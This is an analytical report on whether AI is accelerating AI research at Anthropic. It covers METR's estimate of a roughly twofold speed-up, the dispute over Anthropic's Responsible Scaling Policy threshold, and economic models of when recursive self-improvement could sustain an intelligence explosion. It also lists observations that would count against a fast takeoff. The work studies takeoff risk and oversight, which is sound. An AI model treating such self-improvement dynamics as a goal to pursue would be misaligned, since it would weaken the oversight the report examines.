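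Some of the evidence that AI is the cause comes from interviews and surveys, which METR calls consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. This makes AI a plausible cause, but the interviews could also fit a much smaller effect.

From all this, METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, for example, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so the help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

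| Current pace relative to the earlier period | Pace without AI's added contribution | Factor due to AI's added contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

These factors cover only the increase in AI's contribution since the earlier period, so they leave out any help AI was already giving researchers before October 2025. They are also calculated as if the 80% were exact, although METR stresses that it is very uncertain.

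The timing makes the attribution harder. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Suppose the pace had already doubled in late 2025, with AI responsible for half of the increase. Other causes would then have added 0.5 to the pace. For AI to account for 80% of the increase today, one of two things must have happened:

- The other causes have faded and now add only 0.2, while the overall pace is still 2x.
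- The other causes still add 0.5, and AI's contribution has grown so much that the overall pace is now 3.5x.

The first is possible if the other causes included a one-time gain, such as a new training method whose benefits soon ran out. The second is above the range that METR considers likely. Smaller numbers for late 2025 would make the two claims easier to reconcile, but would still require some combination of fading and further acceleration. METR does report signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

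Comparing research areas within Anthropic would be a more direct test. If AI is the main cause, progress should have sped up most in the areas where AI does most of the work. METR received surveys broken down by team and separate measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, so researchers with the same access might be able to do this. Outsiders can't, nor can they check the compute data behind METR's most confident exclusion.

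### Why a 12-fold poll result can fit a twofold speed-up

In informal Slack polls in October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

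Even if every answer were accurate, limited compute could reduce a 12-fold gain to about twofold. In the production function with equal weights on labour and experimental compute, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 12 times the labour give

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

times the research effort. But if staff were really only four times as productive and the elasticity were 1, effort would rise by √4, or 2. Both combinations fit METR's estimate about equally well, so agreement with the company-wide pace does not make the 12x figure more credible.

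With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double effort, while with an elasticity of 1, effort would keep rising as AI improved. We can't tell from METR's result which value is closer to the truth unless someone also measures the staff's real gains.

### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic improvements, training compute, experimental compute and data. METR's understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, so readers can see only the conclusion.

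A bottleneck can keep progress from accelerating without stopping it. If experimental compute limited Anthropic to its current pace, for example, its models would keep improving at about twice the earlier rate, but better AI researchers would add little. METR's finding is therefore stronger evidence that progress will continue than that it will keep getting faster. METR still sees a significant risk of faster acceleration because it found no major bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

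### Why Epoch AI's index shows no similar break

Epoch AI's public index has grown by about 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear break in 2026. If it had grown at 1.9 times the lower rate, it would have gained about 27 points a year. The table shows the index's growth alongside METR's estimates and the figures from Anthropic's system cards.

| Measurement | Models included | Change in the rate of progress |
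|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's | 1.7x |
| METR's main AECI estimate | Anthropic's, including newer unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's wider comparison | All developers' | 1.4x |
| Epoch AI's public index | Leading public models from any developer | No clear break in 2026 |

The three estimates, which rise from 1.5x to 1.9x, draw on overlapping sets of Anthropic's models, so they do not independently confirm a growing acceleration. The estimate of "at least 1.5x" is also consistent with 1.9x. According to Infobae, METR says the difference from the Haiku 5.5 card arose because it added data from new models that Anthropic had not released. Adding models that score above the existing trend would raise the estimate. Such scores could mean that progress is still accelerating,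 or that one or two models are unusually strong.

Unreleased models also explain part of the difference from Epoch AI. A public index can't include a model until the company releases it. If the delay between training and release stays constant, the public trend lags but has the same slope, but if companies start holding models back for longer, public progress can look steady while internal progress speeds up.

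The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd found no clear explanation for the difference between the indices, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while gains in mathematics have more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he considers agentic coding more important for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable for studying recursive acceleration, but faster growth in the AECI may reflect rapid progress in coding, with less change elsewhere.

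A third explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI's frontier trend follows the best model from any company, while METR followed one company. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and a company starts 8 points behind it and catches up in a year. The company gains 23 points, about 1.5 times the frontier's rate, even though the frontier has not accelerated. This extra growth ends once the company reaches the frontier.

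The steady public trend is still evidence against a large, industry-wide acceleration. OpenAI also uses AI agents heavily in its research, and if this were enough to double the pace of progress at every laboratory, we would expect the best public models to reflect it eventually. Several more months of public releases would help show whether a broad speed-up is just slow to appear in public models or whether the speed-up is limited to Anthropic or to coding.

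### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

Brinsa also describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

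METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy, went further, writing in a comment that thezvi quotes that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

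Whether the speedup has reached a factor of two depends partly on what is measured. METR's central estimate is 2x for Anthropic's overall pace compared with its past pace, but about 1.7x for AI's added contribution since the earlier period. A comparison with research done without any AI would give a higher figure than 1.7x, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. If that earlier help had made research 1.2 times as fast, AI's total effect would now be about 2x.

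No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2.03x. An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before a danger is certain, so a plausible case that a company has crossed it should carry considerable weight. If the company waited until the whole range of estimates was above 2x, the pace of progress could have doubled well before it acted.

METR (2026) had raised related concerns in its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. By METR's account, this is roughly what had happened by October, with people still directing most of the work.

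### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

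McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a strong reason to withhold a new training method, but a weaker one to withhold evidence about AI's share of the work, unless that evidence also reveals the methods.

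Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors, while evidence that the company had crossed a safety threshold could worry them. METR reached its conclusions independently, but Anthropic controlled which supporting evidence became public.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. A table with the AECI score and end-of-training date of every model would be especially useful, because outsiders could then try different break dates, leave out the unreleased models, and compare a single jump with a lasting change in slope. The table would not reveal how Anthropic trained any of the models.

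## When would the acceleration sustain itself?

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but laboratories were also adding staff and chips. Whether such an acceleration could continue without more staff and chips depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Cunningham and colleagues modeled this feedback in September 2026. Their rough calculation suggests that it was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The inputs are so uncertain that using a different published estimate for one of them reverses the result.

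### A race between more researchers and harder problems

The model is a loop with three steps. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, higher efficiency produces more capable AI models from the same training compute, and those models add to research effort. "Research effort" combines human researchers, AI agents and experiments into a single quantity.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a world where AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether the acceleration continues depends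 on how many papers the following doublings require.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but its difficulty grows faster than the workforce in only one of them. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, efficiency would double every two months and growth would stay exponential.

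Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found that steady progress requires ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates for software and AI algorithms suggest the same, so any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from AI's own contribution to research.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In its usual form, leaving out a constant,

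growth rate of efficiency = R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort and A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises.

If efficiency doubles, the denominator grows by a factor of 2^β, so research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep progress at the same pace. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. When r is high, a small increase in effort is enough.

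The loop has to supply this extra effort. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and e the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. Doubling efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^(e·c). This is more than the required 2^(1/r) if

r × e × c > 1

When the product is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with staff and compute held constant. When it is below 1, research is still faster than it would be without AI, but progress slows once staff and compute stop growing. The product can change as AI improves, so it may rise above 1 and later fall back below it.

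### What the available numbers give

When efficiency is growing steadily, the return to research, r, is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and computing capacity have each grown at about that rate. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

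To estimate c, they measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that one ECI point is one unit of the logarithm of capability. Models' scores rise by about 4.5 ECI points with each doubling of training compute. If doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its compute, then c = 6.5.

On this scale, e is the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point. There is almost no direct evidence about it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate the value it would need:

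1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. If uplift went from nothing to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, then

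e = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The full product is 0.56, well below 1. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to grow almost 12-fold. Staff polls in October 2026 did give a figure of about 12x, but for a newer model that presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

The weakest input is e, because its calculation combines an uplift figure for one model with the ECI score of another, and the uplift is probably an overestimate. The calculation also averages over 16 points, which could hide a recent increase. If the first 8 points had no effect on research and the last 8 produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent value of e would be ln 4 / 8, or 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think e is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers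 far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The value of 0.087 is also too high because the 4x figure describes people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share applies to research as a whole, and labour and compute are neither strong complements nor strong substitutes, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times, and e would be about 0.03.

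Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate e from a laboratory's spending, as

e = γ × S

where S is the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers. The factor γ says how much extra inference compute one ECI point is worth, and older estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend half its R&D budget on AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15 it would have to spend all of it. Laboratories don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. The estimates of γ date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so this is a weak check, but it also suggests that the loop was well below the threshold.

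The return to research is also uncertain, mainly because estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely. The table applies several of these estimates to the same formula, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year. The results for estimates other than 3x are simple arithmetic and don't come from the paper.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research (r) | e needed | Product if e = 0.087 |
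|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 3x (initial training) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 3.5x (whole training process) | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 10x (whole training process) | 2.10 | 0.07 | 1.18 |

With the 10x estimate, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and the same 9% per point is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

But a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency fits poorly with the other inputs. If c is 6.5 and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, such a gain should raise the ECI by 6.5 × (ln 10 + ln 4.5), or about 25 points a year. The public index has risen by only 14 to 16 points a year, close to the 17 or so implied by the 3x estimate. To reconcile a tenfold gain with 15 points a year, c would have to be about 3.9, which raises the threshold back to 0.12. This favours the original conclusion only moderately, because estimates of training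 compute since 2024 are poor.

The method also assumes steady growth. While progress is speeding up, dividing the two growth rates underestimates r, because efficiency has not yet caught up with the growth in effort. If progress at Anthropic is now twice as fast, figures from the steady years may no longer describe it well. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

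### What full automation would change

On the figures above, doubling efficiency raises research effort by at most about half. If AI did all the research, doubling efficiency could double research effort, because the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. In the formula, e × c would then be 1, and the loop would sustain itself whenever r was above 1. Forethought examines this case. Its r, like the one in the economists' model, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

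Most of its estimates of r come from Epoch AI's work on how fast algorithms improved as the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought bases its estimate of r mostly on computer vision, then adjusts it upwards for two reasons. Improvements made after initial training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and entirely new abilities that efficiency measures miss might raise it by up to another factor of two. Its best guess is then 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this to 0.5 to 2 because past improvements came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and with fixed hardware that power would not grow.

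The conclusion depends on both upward adjustments, which are judgements. Without them, halving the computer vision estimate of 1.4 to account for fixed hardware gives an r of 0.7, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Forethought considers a self-sustaining loop "at least decently likely" but says that nobody can be confident either way.

Even with r at 0.7, full automation could bring a large burst of progress. Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that a huge automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took 30 days and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, so the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in 300 days, but the next two doublings would take about another 316 days. With r at 3, each doubling would take 63%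 as long as the last, and the first five would take about 73 days.

The initial burst comes from the sudden increase in the number of researchers and doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, so a very fast year after automation would be compatible with either value of r. In the later study that also considered full automation, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

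### Delays and losses between one model and the next

The economists' model treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. His condition resembles the one above, but he writes it like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

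Here a is how much a gain in capability could speed up later research, σ is how much harder research becomes as capability rises, and χ is the fraction of the potential speed-up that reaches the successor. If the result is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains in later models, while if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

Suppose a is 1.6 times σ. The reproduction number is then 0.8 if half of the potential speed-up gets through, and 1.2 if three quarters does. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by getting better at testing and using its agents' ideas, without the agents becoming more capable. χ can be high even when people take part in the process, if they evaluate AI's work quickly, and it can be low for a highly autonomous agent if most of its results fail when researchers try them at a larger scale.

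Staff surveys don't measure this fraction. If someone produces four times as much with AI, but much of the extra work never affects the next model, an estimate of e based on the fourfold gain will be too high.

The delay limits the speed of a self-sustaining loop. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain in capability can grow by at most half per development cycle. If a cycle takes six months, as in Burtsev's main scenarios, the gain needs at least ten months to double. With a one-month cycle, it could double in under two months. More researchers and chips can bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but raising the limit requires a shorter cycle.

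Forethought suggests that a laboratory could shorten the cycle by using part of each efficiency gain to make training runs faster. If methods become 30 times as efficient, for example, the laboratory can cut the length of its training runs to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But in this example, about a third of the efficiency gain, measured in doublings, goes to saving time instead of improving the model, which weakens the loop that shorter runs are meant to speed up.

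Burtsev also shows that laboratories can cross the threshold together even when none would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together their reproduction number is 1.1. Laboratories could gain from each other's work through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, and they would gain less if they kept their best methods secret. All of Burtsev's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ for an AI laboratory.

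### Why a strong loop may fade or stay narrow

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce growth spurts. If training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, Amdahl's law limits the overall efficiency gain to a factor of two.

The loop weakens as the AI-assisted process improves. At the start, a 1% improvement in that process cuts the total cost by about 0.5%. After a tenfold improvement, another 1% cuts the total cost by only 0.09%. A loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would then have a strength of about 0.27. It could recover only if AI also learned to improve the other process.

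AI is likely to help most where researchers can test an idea with little compute, for example by measuring whether a change makes a model run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes far more compute. AI may also help more with some kinds of data work than others. Better filtering of training text seems to give a one-time gain, while AI might keep improving the tasks that laboratories use for reinforcement learning.

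Acceleration can resume after it fades. Sunehag describes an S-shaped pattern in which a new method starts slowly, brings rapid progress as its use spreads, and then yields less as opportunities run out, until another method takes over. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can push a fading loop back above the threshold.

The loop could also sustain itself without making AI much better at most other work. It needs only the abilities that help researchers find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, the ones that matter to the wider economy, might benefit less and less from better algorithms, perhaps because they depend on data that is hard to collect. If efficiency grew twice as fast but each gain improved broad capabilities half as much, they would improve no faster than before.

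Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. They expect it to be concentrated in areas such as software and mathematics, where AI can check its own results. It could still spread, because a system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way to learn from far less data, which could help with almost everything.

The most serious technical objection to a software-only loop is that better algorithms may need larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that methods for initial training improved by about 2.5x a year at the largest scales but only 1.5x at small ones. The usual model assumes that capability depends on A × T, where T is training compute, so that better methods can always make up for less compute. Cunningham and colleagues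 offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more compute, however many researchers it has, so c in the condition has fallen to zero.

The historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories expected ever more compute, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best in small training runs. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might search for such methods, as academic groups with small budgets already do. Whether they would find enough is unknown, because the field has never had to make progress for long on fixed compute. Forethought also warns that returns could diminish faster if compute stopped growing. Each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements possible,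 and fixed hardware would end that supply.

### Loops that the calibration leaves out

Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power needed to run finished models, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. This creates a second loop, whose strength adds to that of the first, so a laboratory could pass the threshold even if neither loop would be strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because in METR's NanoGPT experiment the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

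In a third loop, revenue and investment pay for more compute and data. Once this loop is included, compute no longer has to be treated as a constant outside input.

As a rough example, suppose a laboratory's budget triples in a year in which its models gain 15 ECI points, entirely because of the better models. Each point then raises the budget by ln 3 / 15 ≈ 0.073, or about 7%. If spending on training compute rises in proportion, the loop through training compute has a strength of 0.073 × 6.5, or about 0.48. Adding the 0.56 from the calibration above gives 1.04, just over the threshold. Spending on experiments and AI researchers would add more.

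Attributing the whole budget increase to better models overstates their effect, because laboratories rely heavily on outside investors, who pay for expected progress as well as for what current models can do. If better models accounted for half of the increase, the two loops would add up to only 0.8. The evidence that AI is raising output across the economy is weaker still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

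The loop through money is also much slower than one that needs only software, because it requires new chips and data centres. It could make AI progress accelerate over several years but is unlikely to produce a sudden jump within months. People outside the industry can interrupt it more easily, too. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

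## Which observations would count against a fast takeoff?

An observation counts against the fast-takeoff thesis when it would be surprising if the thesis were true but unsurprising if it were false. A year without an economic boom is weak evidence by this test, because it is consistent with both the early part of a fast takeoff and a world where no takeoff ever comes.

### How to weigh an observation

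The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the thesis is true) / P(observation if the rival is true)

The odds of the thesis against its rival after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

Suppose frontier models improve no faster in 2027 than in 2026. The table shows how this might change the estimates of someone who initially gave a fast takeoff a 50% probability, divided between the gradual version and the version where acceleration begins only after full automation. All the starting numbers are illustrative.

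| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a steady 2027 if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Takeoff only after full automation | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| No fast takeoff | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Compared with no fast takeoff, the gradual version has a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or one seventh, and its probability falls from 30% to 6%. The full-automation version has a ratio of 60/70, and its probability rises slightly because the gradual version's falls so much. Its ratio is below 1 only because full automation might have arrived during 2027 and ended the steady trend. Flat readings today can therefore make the gradual version much less likely while barely changing the probability of the full-automation version.

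If progress sped up instead, the ratio for the gradual version would be 90/30, or 3. A speed-up would be weaker evidence for the gradual version than a steady year would be against it, because progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback, such as a new training method.

The result depends heavily on the 10%. A believer in gradual takeoff who gave a steady year a 40% chance would have a ratio of 4/7 and hardly need to change their mind, so forecasters should state such numbers before the year starts. They also can't multiply ratios from several observations unless the observations are independent. Capability indices and time horizons are not independent, since both come from test scores.

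### Six observations that would count against it

The cut-offs below are illustrative, since no laboratory or forecasting group has committed itself to a list like this.

| Observation | Cut-off | Period | Against gradual takeoff | Against takeoff after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift rises but capability growth doesn't | Measured uplift doubles, while yearly growth in the ECI changes by less than 20% | 12 months, starting one development cycle after the rise in uplift | Strong | Weak |
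| Growth falls back when compute growth slows | Compute's exponential growth rate halves, and capability growth falls by at least 40% | 12 to 18 months | Strong | Moderate |
| The gain in research effort per ECI point stays flat or falls | Below 15%, with no rise over three model generations | 12 to 18 months | Strong | Weak |
| Horizons on untidy research work stop growing | The 50% horizon on a fixed set of past requests grows by less than a quarter | 12 months | Moderate | Moderate |
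| The cost of each further improvement outruns what AI saves | Research spending per ECI point, including the cost of agents, rises as fast as it did before 2025 | 2 years | Moderate | Weak |
| The acceleration proves to be a single step | Capability growth stays within 20% of its 2026 rate, or falls, while other inputs grow as before | 2 years | Strong | Weak |

If uplift doubled and capability growth stayed the same, that would count against the gradual version of a fast takeoff, because a fast takeoff needs the rate of progress to rise. AI might have saved time on work that wasn't holding research back, or new ideas might have become harder to find as quickly as AI helped researchers find them. In the second case, AI would still be contributing by keeping progress from slowing.

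The 40% cut-off for a compute slowdown comes from the figures used to calibrate the feedback loop. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute contributes about 9.8 ECI points a year and better methods about 7.1. If compute's growth rate halved and AI kept methods improving at their old pace, the yearly gain would fall from 16.9 points to 12, or by 29%. If AI couldn't make up for the missing compute and methods slowed in proportion, the gain would fall by 50%. A drop of more than 40% is closer to the second case. A drop that large would also be some evidence against the full-automation version, because it might mean that new methods need larger training runs, whether people or AI invent them. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or slow economic growth may constrain compute, so this test could happen without anyone arranging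 it.

Forecasters already disagree about the gain per ECI point. The economists roughly estimate that it has averaged 9% since early 2025, while a self-sustaining loop needs 15%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the gain must have been rising recently. They extend that rise in a straight line and project an AI that can replace a company's researchers in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Three model generations without a rise would undermine that projection.

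If AI stopped improving at untidy work, that would count against both versions of a fast takeoff, because full automation also requires AI to do the parts of research that a program can't score. It would delay the full-automation version but not refute it. Calculated from OpenAI's success rates, the 50% horizon was still doubling about every five months in 2026, so there is no sign of such a stall yet.

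The cost of each unit of AI progress needs to be compared with its past trend. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit has cost more than the last. But steady progress on a growing budget would produce the same pattern. If a laboratory's budget triples every year and its models gain 15 points every year, the cost per point also triples. If the yearly gain jumped to 28.5 points, the cost per point would rise only 1.6-fold that year, but it would triple again the next year unless growth sped up again. Only repeated acceleration can keep the cost rising more slowly for long, which is why the cut-off covers two years.

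METR estimates that Anthropic's own capability index grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate in the year to October 2026. If one unusually good set of models caused this single step, growth should return to about its earlier rate. If AI raised the pace once, growth should stay near 1.9 times that rate, and if the same proportional rise happens again, it should reach about 3.6 times. Such estimates are noisy (METR's confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8), so a single year of data could distinguish 1 from 3.6 but might not distinguish 1.9 from either.

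Interconnects' essay on lossy self-improvement predicted something like a one-time jump. It said that 2026 would feel like a huge advance, as AI improved the whole process of building models, but that friction would keep the long-run trend closer to a straight line than an exponential. The 2026 speed-up therefore fits this sceptical view as well as it fits gradual takeoff, though the two views predict different trends after it.

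### What would count in favour

For most of these observations, the opposite result would count in favor of a fast takeoff. The strongest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be capability growth that sped up several times in a row while staff and compute grew no faster than before. A gain of more than 15% per ECI point in a controlled comparison of two models would also be strong evidence, as would capability growth that held up through a long slowdown in compute.

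Development cycles that stay the same length would be evidence against the most extreme form of an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord considers the time each round of the feedback loop takes a neglected but pivotal quantity. If every new model took at least three months to build, a laboratory could complete at most four rounds a year, however capable its AI became. Progress could not then become infinite by any particular date, because that would require the rounds to keep shrinking towards zero. It could still become extremely fast, since each round could bring a larger gain than the last, so constant cycle length is much weaker evidence against a tenfold rise in the pace.

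METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters which results would change their minds. Eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

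| Group | Median probability | If AI wins on month-long projects | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 |

The result would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change theirs. The ratios are approximate because they come from group medians, but they suggest that the experts either already expected such a success or thought something else would determine whether progress accelerated. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

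A single saturated benchmark is generally weak evidence for or against a fast takeoff. If believers and sceptics both expect AI to reach the top of it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 when AI does.

GDP is also a poor test, because people disagree about what a takeoff would do to the economy. The experts in METR's pilot put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, at over 18%. The superforecasters put each below 0.5%, and a gap remained even in forecasts that assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Someone who expects a fast takeoff but shares the superforecasters' view of its effects would therefore see an ordinary year for the economy as little evidence against it.

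A delayed release is also about equally likely whether or not a fast takeoff is coming. A company may postpone a model because it fails a safety test, because chips are scarce, or because the company wants to keep the model for its own research. Only the last reason would suggest a takeoff, and outsiders usually can't tell why a release was delayed.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The most detailed fast-takeoff forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, which starts in 2025, full automation of coding leads to superintelligence during 2027.

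An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything the AI 2027 scenario placed in August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), were stricter in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to around 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

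The average combines very different results. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's 80% horizon was growing slightly faster than the forecasters' model implied, but a third slower than the trajectory they had published, which contained an error.

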